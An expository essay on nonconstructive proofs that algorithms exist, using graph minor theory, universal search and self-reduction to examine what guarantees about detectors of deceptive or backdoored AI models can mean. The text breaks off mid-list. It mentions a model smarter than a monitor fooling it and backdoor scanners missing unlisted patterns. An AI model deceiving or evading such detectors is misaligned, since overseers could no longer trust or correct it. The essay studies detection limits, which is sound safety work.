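# What nonconstructive proofs that an algorithm exists teach about interpretability guarantees

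## What it means to prove that an algorithm exists without finding it

An existence proof shows that a mathematical object with stated properties exists. The proof is constructive if it also produces the object, or a method for producing it, and nonconstructive if it does not. After a nonconstructive proof that an algorithm exists, mathematicians know that some program solves their problem, and sometimes that a fast one does, but the proof does not give them a program to run.

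Some arguments in AI safety conclude that a detector exists without supplying one. A detector here is a program that classifies a model, or one of its outputs, as having or lacking a dangerous property such as deception or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off). Such an argument offers an existence guarantee, and its value depends on easily missed details of wording, above all on whether "there is a detector" comes before or after "for every model".

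In 1953, Dov Jarden published a widely used example of a nonconstructive proof. It shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let q be √2 raised to the power √2. If q is rational, it is an example, since √2 is irrational. If q is irrational, then q raised to the power √2 is an example, since it equals √2 to the power 2, which is 2. Either way an example exists, but the proof doesn't show which of the two it is. A constructive proof gives a specific example, such as √2 raised to the power log₂9, which equals 3. The exponent log₂9 is irrational because positive whole-number powers of 9 are odd and so never equal a power of 2.

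### Problems, algorithms and running time

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "is n prime?" for every whole number n. An algorithm, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined it precisely in the 1930s, is loosely a computer program that reads a finite string of 0s and 1s. Poonen (2012) explains in *Undecidable Problems* that the string specifies which question in the family the program has to answer. The algorithm decides the problem if it stops with the correct answer on every question, and a problem is undecidable if no algorithm decides it.

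An algorithm that decides a problem in principle can still take too long to use. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if the number of steps it takes never exceeds a fixed power of the input's length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts two old methods from arithmetic. Euclid's algorithm, which finds whether two numbers share a factor, needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit, or about 2,000 for numbers of 400 digits. Trial division looks for a factor of a number by trying the smaller numbers in turn. Its running time grows with the number itself, and so exponentially with the number of digits, and at 400 digits no computer could finish. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on inputs of length n also counts as efficient, so a proof of polynomial running time does not guarantee a program fast enough to use.

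An ordinary algorithm is one program that handles inputs of every length. A non-uniform algorithm is a separate program for each input length, and there need not be any way to compute what those programs are. Equivalently, it is one program plus an advice string, which is extra information that depends only on the input's length and is supplied from outside, with no explanation of how it was obtained.

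Testing for primes gives a benign example. The Miller–Rabin test makes a random choice, and for any composite (non-prime) number, at least three out of four possible choices reveal that it is composite. Suppose we make n such choices in advance and use them for all n-bit numbers. The chance that all n choices miss a particular composite number is at most 4⁻ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ such numbers, so the chance that the list fails on any of them is below 2⁻ⁿ. Since that is less than 1, at least one list works for all n-bit numbers and can serve as the advice string. The argument proves that nearly all lists work, but it doesn't identify one. Mathematicians have found that the short list 2, 7 and 61 works for all numbers of up to 32 bits.

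### Runs of sevens in π

Whether the decimal expansion of π contains n sevens in a row is a decision problem, with one question for each n. The obvious program computes digits and looks for the run. It will eventually find the run if one exists, but otherwise it continues forever, and the person watching can never conclude that the answer is no.

Zach (2005) reports in *Intuitionists need new examples* that π has ten consecutive sevens starting at digit 22,869,046,249, so it contains a run of n sevens for every n up to 10. Rapaport and Velleman (2009) explain that an infinite run is impossible because it would make π rational. It is much harder to determine whether a run of 1,000 occurs. R-bloggers' *Does every finite string of numbers appear within π?* (2026) quotes a television character who wrongly infers that π must contain every number because it never repeats. The number 0.101001000100001…,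 with one more zero each time, never repeats either, but contains no sevens.

Yet a very fast algorithm decides the problem. *Non-constructive proofs of decidability?* (2011) gives the argument, with ones in place of sevens. Any run of n sevens contains all the shorter runs. So either runs of every length occur, and the program "answer yes to everything" is correct, or there is a longest run, of some length N, and the correct program is "answer yes if n is at most N, and otherwise no". Since each possible N gives a different program, the argument yields an infinite list of programs, each about a line long, of which exactly one is correct. Nobody knows which, though "yes to everything" is the natural guess because the digits look random.

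Intuitionists, who accept only constructive proofs, would reject the argument's "either … or" step. As *Intuitionism* (2021) explains, they require a proof of "P or Q" to include a proof of P or a proof of Q, and here we have neither. Its example is whether π contains a block of 99 nines. Calculating enough digits will find the block if it exists, but showing that it doesn't exist would take a clever argument. People who test AI models for bad behaviour are in much the same position, since one instance settles the question but a long search that finds none leaves it open.

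### Two programs, one of them right

The π problem contains infinitely many questions. Poonen remarks that for a single yes-or-no question, some algorithm always outputs the correct answer, even if nobody knows which algorithm it is. A University of Illinois course includes an exercise on this point from Michael Sipser's textbook. In the exercise, a set contains just one string, which is 1 if people will someday find life on Mars and 0 if they never will. Membership in the set is decidable whether or not people ever find life there, because the set is either {0} or {1}, and a trivial program decides each.

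If "deceptive" has a definite meaning, a given AI model either is deceptive or is not. Of two programs, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no", one is therefore a perfect detector for that model, and it finishes in a single step. This is true whether the model's deception leaves plain traces in its internals or is impossible to reveal by any examination. So proving only that a detector exists for this model doesn't show that examining the model could reveal deception, and it can't support a safety case.

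The claim that a detector exists becomes informative when one detector has to work for many models. Suppose there are a million models, some honest and some deceptive. A table with one entry per model would still work, and such a table always exists. But suppose the detector can be at most 1,000 bits long. There are 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible patterns of answers and fewer than 2 to the power 1,001 programs that short, so for almost every pattern no short detector exists. If one does exist, the deceptive models must share something that a short program can detect.

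The claim that a detector exists can also be substantive for a single model, provided that the detector has to judge many of the model's outputs. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical alignment organisation, concerns a model that predicts what sensors will show after each of many possible actions. Some actions lead to good readings because the outcome is good and others because they corrupt the sensors, and the detector has to identify the reason for each action. Again a table of correct answers exists, but for action descriptions only 300 bits long it would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A limit on the detector's size rules out the table, and a limit on its running time rules out methods that amount to exhaustive search. Under both limits, the claim that a detector exists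 is a substantive one about the structure of the problem.

### Three statements about detectors

Write bad(M, x) for the true answer to the question whether model M's output on input x has the dangerous property. "Efficient" now means that one fixed polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the input bounds both the size of the program and its running time. The polynomial has to be the same for all models; a bound that could vary freely from model to model would let the table back in. Three claims are then easy to run together:

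- (a) For every model there is an efficient detector. In symbols: for all M there exists an efficient D such that, for all x, D(x) = bad(M, x).
- (b) There is one efficient procedure that turns any model into its detector. In symbols: there exists an efficient T such that, for all M, T(M) is an efficient program D with D(x) = bad(M, x) for all x.
- (c) We have that procedure in hand: a particular program T, together with good reason to believe that it does what (b) requires.

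Each statement implies the ones before it but not the ones after it. In *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Benton raises the gap between (a) and (b) as a difficulty for ARC's research.

(a) does not imply (b). Suppose the "models" are arbitrary computer programs and the dangerous property is halting on input 0. For each program, one of the two constant programs is a correct detector, so (a) holds. A procedure of kind (b) would take any program and return the right constant, so we could use it to decide which programs halt. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Poonen sketches the proof for programs and inputs in general. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to write a program H that halts on input x exactly when program x does not halt on input x. When run on its own code, H would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

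In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI. They use Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every nontrivial property of what a program computes, to conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model satisfies a nontrivial alignment property. They also hold that developers can build models that are provably aligned from the start. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a restricted class of them. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always halts, and in principle one could check it on every input of bounded length. For such networks, the obstacle to (b) is the amount of computation required.

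Factoring shows how the amount of computation required can be an obstacle to finding an algorithm. Let a large number N stand for the model, let the inputs be numbers y, and ask whether N has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than y. For every N there is a tiny detector, which stores the smallest prime factor of N and compares y with it, so (a) holds. Anyone with a procedure of kind (b) could apply it to N, run the resulting detector on different values of y, halve the range each time, and find the factor after at most about 1,330 runs for a 400-digit number. Nobody has published such an efficient way to factor on conventional computers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that well-known cryptographic protocols assume that none exists. For a suitably chosen N, then, nobody can write down the detector, even though it exists and is small.

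The sevens in π show that (b) does not imply (c). Here the number n stands in for the model. One program on the infinite list quickly gives the right answer for every n, so (b) is true. Statement (c) is false because nobody can justify choosing that program over the others, even though it may well be the first on the list. The example is artificial, but graph theory has natural problems with the same gap, where a finite list of forbidden graphs determines a fast test but nobody knows the list.

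### What a guarantee about a detector has to state

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes and how, using its weights and internal activity as well as its answers. One hope is that it will yield detectors. Statement (a) is a precondition for this. ARC argues that if no efficient algorithm can recognise sensor tampering, then no understanding of the model will let us recognise it either. A proof of (a) would remove that worry, but researchers would still have to find the algorithm.

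Even if we have found a detector, its guarantee holds only for some class of models. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a "catastrophe detector" that rates a model's outputs, and objects that a model smarter than the detector could work out how to fool it. A guarantee limited to today's models, or to models no more capable than the detector, does not cover that case.

The guarantee also has to specify the inputs, either as a set on which it always holds or as a probability distribution over which it usually holds. The choice between these matters a lot when failures are rare. If a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a million, a tester needs about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

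A detector has two error rates, the miss rate (the share of dangerous cases that it passes) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags), and one means little without the other. The program that always prints "yes" has a miss rate of zero, but it also flags every harmless case. Suppose that 10 outputs in a million are deceptive and that a detector misses 10% of deceptive outputs and flags 1% of honest ones. The nine deceptive outputs it catches will be mixed in with about 10,000 false alarms.

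One ARC result shows the level of detail required, although its algorithm estimates an average rather than detecting anything. The algorithm uses the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a simple layered network, to estimate the network's mean output. ARC specifies the type of network, the distribution of inputs (Gaussian noise) and the permitted error, and the algorithm is faster than averaging over random samples. The error bound holds on average over random settings of the weights, so the error for any particular network may be well outside it, and a trained network is far from a random draw.

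## Graph properties that are fast to test by an unknown algorithm

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some pairs of them. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that a fast algorithm exists for each of a very large family of yes-or-no questions about graphs. For many of these questions, nobody can write the algorithm down. Mathematicians already wanted to answer several of them, unlike the question about runs of sevens in π.

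### Minors and planar graphs

A graph H is a minor of a graph G if you can turn G into H by deleting vertices, deleting edges and contracting edges. Contracting an edge merges its two ends into one vertex that keeps the neighbours of both. *A Graph Minor* (Mohar, 2006) gives an equivalent description, in which G contains a separate connected piece for each vertex of H, and an edge between two pieces whenever H has an edge between the corresponding vertices.

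The Petersen graph contains K5, the graph of five mutually adjacent vertices, as a minor but not as a subgraph. It consists of an outer pentagon, an inner five-pointed star and five spokes that connect them. Each vertex has only three neighbours, while each vertex of K5 has four, so K5 cannot be a subgraph. But contracting the five spokes merges each vertex of the pentagon with one of the star, which leaves five vertices joined by all ten edges of K5.

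A graph property is minor-closed if every minor of a graph with the property also has it. A graph is planar if it can be drawn in the plane without crossings. Planarity is minor-closed because erasing part of such a drawing or shrinking an edge to a point creates no crossings. Connectedness is not minor-closed, because deleting an edge can split a graph in two.

A graph is planar exactly when it contains neither K5 nor K3,3 as a minor. K3,3 has two groups of three vertices, with an edge from each vertex to every vertex in the other group. Counting edges proves that neither graph is planar. A planar graph with v vertices (at least three) has at most 3v − 6 edges, which is 9 when v is 5, and K5 has 10. A planar graph without triangles has at most 2v − 4 edges, which is 8 when v is 6, and K3,3 has no triangles and 9 edges. Any graph that contains K5 or K3,3 as a minor is therefore nonplanar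 too. The converse, that every nonplanar graph contains one of the two, is much harder to prove. Kazimierz Kuratowski proved a version of it in 1930, and Klaus Wagner restated it for minors in 1937. A program can therefore test for planarity by searching for K5 and K3,3. It has to search for both, because a search for K5 alone would wrongly classify K3,3 as planar.

### From a finite list to a fast test

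An obstruction for a minor-closed property is a graph that lacks the property although all its smaller minors have it. The obstruction set for planarity, for example, consists of K5 and K3,3. A graph has a minor-closed property exactly when it contains none of the property's obstructions as a minor. Robertson and Seymour proved that the obstruction set is always finite, which matters because a program could not check an infinite list. Mohar notes that the series of papers containing the proof took twenty-one years to publish.

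Their theorem is equivalent to the statement that every infinite collection of graphs contains one that is a minor of another. No obstruction for a property can be a minor of another obstruction for it, since the smaller minors of an obstruction all have the property. The set of obstructions for a property must therefore be finite.

Their second result concerns a single fixed graph H. They gave an algorithm that decides whether H is a minor of a graph G with n vertices, in a number of steps at most c·n³, where c depends on H but not on G. The two results combine as follows:

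1. Take any minor-closed property. By the finiteness theorem, there are graphs H₁, …, Hₘ such that G has the property exactly when it contains none of them.
2. For each Hᵢ there is a test that takes at most cᵢ·n³ steps.
3. Run all m tests on G. If any of them finds its minor, G lacks the property, and otherwise G has it.
4. The total is at most (c₁ + … + cₘ)·n³ steps, so the property has a polynomial-time test.

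Only step 1 is nonconstructive. To write the program, someone has to type in the graphs H₁ to Hₘ, but the theorem doesn't give the graphs, their number, or a limit on their size. In *Explicit Bounds for Graph Minors*, Geelen, Huynh and Richter (2013) call the existence of the resulting test "highly non-constructive", because mathematicians know the obstruction set for only a few properties. In *Graph Minor Theory*, Lovász (2005) describes the result as a very unusual "pure existence theorem" for an algorithm.

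The proof that the list is finite doesn't produce the list, because it works by contradiction. Lovász sketches the method for trees, using an argument by Crispin Nash-Williams. Suppose there is an infinite sequence of trees in which no tree fits inside a later one. Among all such sequences, choose one whose first tree is as small as possible, then whose second tree is as small as possible given the first, and so on. Now cut a branch off each tree. The trimmed trees are smaller, so they can't contain another sequence of the same kind, and neither can the branches. It follows that some tree in the original sequence fits inside a later one, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't use any particular tree, so it gives no bound. Graphs in general have no branches to cut, so Robertson and Seymour needed a long theory of their structure to do something comparable. According to *k-apices of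 minor-closed graph classes. I. Bounding the obstructions* (2021), even a restricted version of their theorem is stronger than Π¹₁-CA₀, a system of axioms that suffices for nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

Michael Fellows and Michael Langston saw in the late 1980s that the argument was a general tool. In papers from 1987 onwards they used it to show that polynomial-time tests exist for problems whose difficulty nobody had been able to determine. One came from chip design: can the gates of a circuit be put in a row so that the wiring fits in k tracks? They pointed out that their proofs were nonconstructive twice over. They didn't produce the test, and a test that answers "yes" needn't help anyone find the layout. (Self-reduction, a way to build a solution out of yes-or-no answers, can often fill the second gap.)

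The existence claim is strong because the unknown list is the same for graphs of every size, so a single ordinary program works for all of them without an advice string. If graphs stand in for AI models, the theorem establishes statement (b) about detectors but not (c). The claim also depends on minor-closure, and nobody has found a counterpart for honesty in neural networks. The obvious candidate, closure under deleting parts of a network, fails because deletion may remove the part that makes the network behave well. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a finite list of "deception obstructions".

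### Explicit algorithms that are too slow to run

Suppose we do have the list. We can then write the program, but whether we can run it depends on how the test for a single minor works.

The test relies on treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. A graph has treewidth at most k if it splits into overlapping pieces of at most k + 1 vertices that fit together in a tree-like pattern. *Minor Containment and Disjoint Paths in almost-linear time* (Korhonen, Pilipczuk and Stamoulis, 2024) describes the procedure. If the treewidth of G is large compared with H, then G has an "irrelevant" vertex, whose deletion doesn't change the answer. The algorithm deletes such vertices one at a time until the treewidth is small, then solves the problem piece by piece along the tree. There are at most n deletions, and finding each vertex takes about n² steps, so the total is about n³.

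In 2012 Kawarabayashi, Kobayashi and Reed reduced the search for each irrelevant vertex to about n steps, and so the total to n². Korhonen and colleagues still delete the vertices one at a time, but they update a tree-like description of the graph as it changes, so they can find each irrelevant vertex quickly. Their running time is n^(1+o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. By the finiteness theorem, every minor-closed property has a test with this running time.

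All of these figures leave out the factor that depends on H. In 1987 David Johnson put that factor above 2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑(h/2))) for the original algorithm, where h is the number of vertices in H and 2↑↑m is a tower of m twos, each the exponent of the one below. When h is 4, this is a tower of 65,536 twos. A tower of just five twos has 19,729 digits. In *Graph Minors*, an early survey of their project, Robertson and Seymour (1985) made the "confession" that "most of the algorithms are not practical". *Efficient Graph Minors Theory and Parameterized Algorithms for (Planar) Disjoint Paths* (2020) calls the hidden constants "really, really bad" and notes that such methods are known as "galactic algorithms".

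The size of the factor in the running time depends mostly on how large the treewidth must be before an irrelevant vertex is certain to exist. *Optimal Bounds for the k-Disjoint Paths Problem* (2026) traces the factor to a "linkage function", which gives this threshold for the problem of connecting k pairs of vertices by paths that don't meet. A 2010 proof lowered the known bound on this function enormously, but the new bound is apparently still at least triple exponential in k. When k is 3, 2^(2^(2^k)) is already about 10⁷⁷.

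For a long time some of the constants were unknown as well as huge. Geelen and colleagues observe that Robertson and Seymour said one function they needed was computable but did not indicate how to compute it. The proof of the central theorem about the structure of graphs that lack a given minor also gave no way to calculate the theorem's bounds. Kawarabayashi, Thomas and Wollan found calculable bounds in 2020, and Gorsky, Seweryn and Wiederrecht (2025), in *Polynomial bounds for the Graph Minor Structure Theorem*, reduced them to polynomials with a fully constructive proof. Without calculable bounds, Korhonen and colleagues would have proved only that each H has its own fast algorithm, with no single procedure to cover every H.

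A proof that a polynomial-time detector exists could therefore still leave someone to find the missing data, calculate the constants, and reduce the running time to something a computer can manage. For planarity testing, John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan solved the last of these problems without using the general minor algorithm. The test they published in 1974 runs in time proportional to n, with a small constant.

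### Linkless embedding: the list turned up

A graph can be placed in three-dimensional space with its edges as flexible strings. The placement, or embedding, is linkless if no two separate cycles are linked like the rings of a chain. Checking one embedding is a finite task, but a graph has infinitely many, and it isn't obvious how to rule them all out. *Extremal density for sparse minors and subdivisions* (2020) notes that before Robertson and Seymour's results, nobody knew whether testing a graph for a linkless embedding was decidable. Having a linkless embedding is a minor-closed property, so their results immediately implied that a cubic-time test exists.

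John Conway and Cameron Gordon had shown in 1983 that every embedding of the graph K6 contains a linked pair of triangles. K6 has six vertices, all adjacent to each other, and contains ten pairs of separate triangles. Pulling one edge through another can change the number of pairs that are linked an odd number of times, but only by an even amount, because the two edges lie in opposite triangles of exactly two pairs. This number is odd in one embedding, and you can reach all the others by pulling edges through each other, so it is odd in every embedding, which means at least one pair is always linked.

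K6 belongs to the Petersen family, seven graphs that you can turn into each other by replacing a triangle with a three-pointed star or the reverse. Horst Sachs conjectured that these seven are the only obstructions, and Lovász reports that Robertson, Seymour and Robin Thomas proved it. An ordinary program can now run the test, which *A brief survey on intrinsically knotted and linked graphs* (2020) describes as checking whether any of the seven is a minor of the given graph.

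The finiteness theorem had shown that a complete, finite list existed, which is useful to know before looking for it. It did not help find the seven graphs, and showing that there was no eighth took a separate proof about linked cycles.

### The torus: a test without the list

The torus is the surface of a ring doughnut. K5 and K3,3 can both be drawn on it without crossings, so its obstructions are larger graphs. The complete list for the projective plane, a one-sided surface, has 35 graphs. Nobody has the complete list for the torus. Ulrigg (2026), in *Toroidal Obstructions with No K_5 Minor*, reports that Wendy Myrvold and Jennifer Woodcock had collected 17,535 obstructions, and adds 22 more.

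Ulrigg also completes the list of obstructions with no K5 minor. There are exactly 74, each with 10 to 14 vertices. Earlier work had found that exactly four obstructions have no K3,3 minor. All the others, known and unknown, contain both K5 and K3,3 as minors. Only one of the 74 was missing from the earlier collection, which suggests that the collection covers obstructions without a K5 minor well, but this is little evidence about larger graphs.

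Yet fast tests for the torus have existed for decades. In the 1990s Bojan Mohar found an algorithm that runs in time proportional to n for any fixed surface. A reader's comment on Computational Complexity's *Graph Minor Theorem and Non Const Algorithms* (2008) explains that the algorithm either constructs an embedding or finds a forbidden subgraph. It works directly on the drawing and doesn't need a list of obstructions. It also returns a certificate that anyone can check, since a drawing on the torus proves that the answer is yes.

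A working test and a limit on the size of the obstructions make the list computable in principle, by testing every graph up to that size and keeping the smallest ones that fail. *A quasi-polynomial bound for the minimal excluded minors for a surface* (2025) gives such a limit, which grows only moderately with the complexity of the surface. But there are about 6 × 10³⁸ different graphs on 20 vertices alone, so nobody will complete the torus list by brute force.

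The torus is the more encouraging of these two cases for anyone who wants a detector, because researchers found a fast and correct test without knowing every way a graph can fail to embed in the torus.

### Knotless embedding: neither the list nor a proven test

An embedding is knotless if none of its cycles forms a knot. Having a knotless embedding is also a minor-closed property, so a fast test exists. Conway and Gordon showed that K7 has no such embedding, and for years K7 and thirteen relatives were the only known obstructions. The count reached 41 with little help from computers, then 264 in 2017. *Three thousand obstructions to knotless embedding* (Mattman and Pavelescu, 2026) raises the count to 3,028. Mattman and Pavelescu call it a "daunting challenge" even to bound the number that remain. They found an obstruction in a family of related graphs that has at least eight million members,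 and they do not know the family's full size.

Finding any of the 3,028 known obstructions as a minor of a graph proves that the graph has no knotless embedding, but finding none doesn't prove that it has one, because the graph may contain an unlisted obstruction. Testing against this partial list therefore gives no false alarms, but its miss rate is unknown. The list is complete for graphs with up to 10 vertices, or with up to 23 edges, so a pass is conclusive for those graphs. A scanner that checks AI models for known backdoor patterns can likewise miss unfamiliar ones, and its list usually isn't known to be complete for any class of models.

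A program can also work through all the ways of drawing a graph in space, starting with the simplest, and check each cycle for knots. Wolfgang Haken showed in 1961 that an algorithm can recognise an unknotted loop. The program finds a knotless embedding if one exists and otherwise runs forever, like the search for a run of sevens in π.

Most of the recent progress comes from a program by Miller and Naimi. *An Algorithm for Detecting Intrinsically Knotted Graphs* (2011) describes the program and claims only that it recognises "some (possibly all)" graphs that have no knotless embedding. The program looks for embeddings that avoid a certain pattern of linked cycles. If every embedding contains the pattern, every embedding contains a knot. Joel Foisy asked whether a graph that has an embedding without the pattern must also have one without knots, and the question is still open. Mattman and Pavelescu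 write that they have succeeded whenever they have tried to convert one kind of embedding into the other. They still list a yes answer to Foisy's question as an assumption, and for many of their 3,028 graphs the claim that no smaller minor is an obstruction depends on it.

As of July 2026, mathematicians had proved that an almost-linear-time test exists, but no one had proved that any particular procedure, fast or slow, is correct for all graphs. The theorem that guarantees the test exists was published more than twenty years ago.

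### A program that decides the property does not give the list

Even a correct program for knotless embedding may not reveal the property's obstructions. Fellows and Langston proved in 1989 that no algorithm can take any program that decides a minor-closed property and compute the property's obstruction set. Courcelle, Downey and Fellows (1997), in *A Note on the Computability of Graph Minor Obstruction Sets*, remark that this result is close to a direct corollary of Rice's theorem and has little to do with graphs.

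Turing's halting problem gives a short proof that no general method can compute obstruction sets from tests. For any program P, we can build a test D that takes a graph with n vertices, runs P for n steps, and outputs "no" if P has halted by then and "yes" otherwise. D always finishes quickly, and the property it tests is minor-closed because a minor never has more vertices than the original graph. If P never halts, every graph has the property and the obstruction set is empty. If P halts after t steps, only graphs with fewer than t vertices have the property, and the only obstruction is the graph with t vertices and no edges. A method that computed the obstruction set from D would therefore determine whether P halts, which no method can do for every program.

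D's user can easily run D on every graph with up to 50 vertices (in this case, one graph of each size is enough) and record any obstruction that turns up. If none does, the user can't tell whether to stop there or go on to 51, because a stopping rule is always missing. Reading D's code doesn't help in general either, since the theorem assumes that the code is available.

Courcelle and colleagues strengthened the result by replacing the program with something more informative, a definition of the property in monadic second-order logic, which is a formal language for statements about vertices, edges and sets of them. For any statement φ in this language, we can write down the property "no minor of G satisfies φ", which is minor-closed. Its obstruction set is empty exactly when no finite graph satisfies φ, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's work implies that no algorithm can decide whether that is the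 case. So even an exact formal definition of failure is not, in general, enough to compute the list of minimal failures.

Fellows and Langston did find extra information that is enough to compute the full list of obstructions. *On computing graph minor obstruction sets* (Cattell, Dinneen and colleagues, 2000) gives the full argument. In addition to a program that tests the property, the method uses a bound on the treewidth of the obstructions and a way to sort partial graphs into finitely many types, where partial graphs of the same type are interchangeable for the property. It then finds the list by searching through graphs of increasing treewidth. The proof that the search stops depends on the graph minor theorem, so nobody can calculate beforehand how long it will take without also having a bound on the number of types.

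These conditions help explain why the torus and knotless embedding have fared so differently. Cattell and colleagues describe the sorting for the torus as relatively easy and the treewidth bound as known, though very large, but they say that researchers could not construct the sorting for knotless embedding. When both the sorting and the bound are available and the numbers are small, the method works in practice, and programs based on it have computed previously unknown obstruction sets.

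### Sylver Coinage

The game Sylver Coinage gives a smaller example of an unknown finite list. Two players take turns naming positive whole numbers. Nobody may name a sum of numbers already named, with repetitions allowed, and whoever names 1 loses. After 4 and 7, for instance, 8, 11 and 15 are unavailable. The problem is to determine which opening moves win.

Every prime from 5 upwards wins as an opening move. *Partizan Subtraction Games* (2021) mentions that the proof uses strategy stealing and a result of James Joseph Sylvester. Suppose the opener names such a prime p and the opponent replies with n, which is greater than 1 and not a multiple of p. Sylvester showed that the largest number still available is t = pn − p − n. Naming any other available number makes t unavailable. If naming t wins, the opener names t. If it doesn't, the opponent would have a winning reply m. But m makes t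 unavailable anyway, so the opener can name m instead and reach the same position. One of the two moves wins, but, as in Jarden's proof about irrational powers, the argument doesn't show which.

Other openings with a prime factor p of at least 5 lose, because the opponent can reply with p and reach the same winning position as if they had opened with it. That leaves the numbers with no prime factors except 2 and 3, such as 16, 18 and 24. If one of these wins, all its larger multiples lose, since the opponent can reply with the winning number. So no winning number of this kind divides another. But any infinite set of numbers of the form 2ᵃ3ᵇ contains one that divides another, so only finitely many of them can win.

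It follows that a simple program decides which openings win. It factors the number and, if there are no prime factors other than 2 and 3, looks the number up in a finite table whose contents nobody knows. The table must be finite for the same reason as for graphs, with "divides" in place of "is a minor of", and here the whole proof takes a few lines.

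## Running an algorithm nobody has identified, when its answers can be checked

Someone who tests graphs against an incomplete list of obstructions can get a wrong answer and never notice. But if a known, fast procedure can check each answer, we can try every possible program, because a wrong program's output will fail the check. Such checks need a certificate, which is evidence that accompanies an answer and makes it quick to verify.

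### Universal search

Take the problem of writing a large number N as a product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding the factors seems to be hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method for all problems of this kind, now called universal search. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, write it as a short loop:

1. Start with k = 1.
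2. Take every program of at most k bits. If a program has L bits, run it on the problem for 2^(k−L) steps.
3. Check every answer that a program proposes. If one passes, print it and stop.
4. If none passes, increase k by 1 and go back to step 2.

Each extra bit halves a program's share of the time, so a program of L bits gets about 2^(−L) of the total. The programming language must not allow any program to be the beginning of another, since otherwise the shares could add up to more than 1.

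Suppose the fastest program for the problem has L bits and needs t steps on a particular input, including the check. It gets enough time in the first phase k for which 2^(k−L) is at least t, and for that k, 2^k is less than 2 × 2^L × t. Phase k takes at most 2^k steps, and all phases up to and including k take less than twice that. So the search stops within 4 × 2^L × t steps, if we ignore the time spent switching between programs. Since L does not depend on the input, universal search is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor, even if nobody has found the best program.

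Chen and Flum point out in *On Optimal Inverters* that no algorithm can even list the programs that solve such a problem correctly. Universal search doesn't need that list, because it only has to check the programs' answers. If a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring exists, the four-step loop above is already one, and anyone can implement it today. In the terms used earlier for detectors, universal search takes us from statement (b), that an efficient procedure exists, to statement (c), that we have one.

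Nobody factors numbers this way because the constant factor is too large. For a program of 200 bits, the length of 25 characters of text, it is 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If that program took a microsecond to run, the search would take about 10⁵⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Schaul and Schmidhuber consider even 50 bits impractical. The factor is then about 10¹⁵, so the search would take 36 years to run a program that takes a microsecond on its own.

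Giving short codes to the programs an expert would try first makes the method usable. One experiment combined two known solvers for logical formulas, one of them with many different random seeds, and ran them on 100 formulas with 250 variables each. The combination was never more than three times slower than the better solver. But it could only run algorithms that people had already written, which is no help when the existence proof concerns an algorithm that nobody has found.

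Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he argues that people must have a fairly efficient universal method of guessing, since their brains evolved for purposes other than proving theorems. He notes that every wasted bit in a program's encoding doubles the search time, and he poses the open question of whether some search algorithm is so good that no other can be ten times faster, even on a selected infinite set of inputs.

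### When nobody can check the answers

The check in step 3 is essential because, for almost any wrong answer, there is a very short program that prints it. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) replaces this check on the answer with a check on the program. Its algorithm searches all formal proofs for a proof that some program computes the required function within a stated time. It spends 10% of its time on the proofs, 10% on working out the time bounds, and 80% on running the program with the best bound so far.

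For large inputs, the resulting algorithm is about five times slower than the fastest program that has such a proof, provided that program's time bound is quick to compute. It also has a fixed delay that doubles with each additional bit of proof length and exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps for a 1,000-bit proof.

Hutter's method would in principle apply to a detector whose individual verdicts nobody can check, but only if someone first formally defined the property to be detected. Hutter says his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems, and detecting deception is currently one of them.

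### Getting solutions out of yes-or-no answers

Universal search can't use a program that prints only "yes", because the output contains no solution to check. For many problems, self-reduction gets around this by running the program on a series of related yes-or-no questions and building a solution from the outputs.

The standard example is satisfiability. A logical formula combines variables, each true or false, with "and", "or" and "not", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. Suppose a program decides whether formulas are satisfiable, and it returns "yes" for ours. To find such an assignment, we set the first variable to "true" and run the program on the formula that remains. If it returns "yes", we keep the value, and otherwise we change it to "false". We then do the same for each remaining variable in turn. A formula with 300 variables takes 301 runs, including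 the initial one, and the result is a complete assignment that we can check by evaluating the formula once.

We don't have to trust the program when it returns "yes", because an unsatisfiable formula will lead to a final assignment that fails the check. If it wrongly returns "no" at the start, we have no assignment to check and the error goes unnoticed.

Bellare and Goldwasser's *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search* distinguishes this well-known fact about satisfiability from the general question of whether finding a solution always reduces to deciding whether one exists. Factoring shows why the answer is not obvious. A fast test can establish that a 400-digit number is composite, but nobody knows an efficient way to get the factors from such tests. Similarly, a detector might correctly report that a model misbehaves somewhere without giving users any way to find where.

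### Minor tests that find their own obstructions

In 1989 Fellows and Langston used self-reduction to turn many of the unknown graph tests from the previous section into explicit programs. Langston (2012), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability, A Prehistory*, illustrates the result with the problem of deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. For each fixed k, having such a cover is a minor-closed property, so it has a finite obstruction set.

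The program starts with an empty list of obstructions and treats an input graph G as follows:

1. If G contains a listed obstruction as a minor, answer "no".
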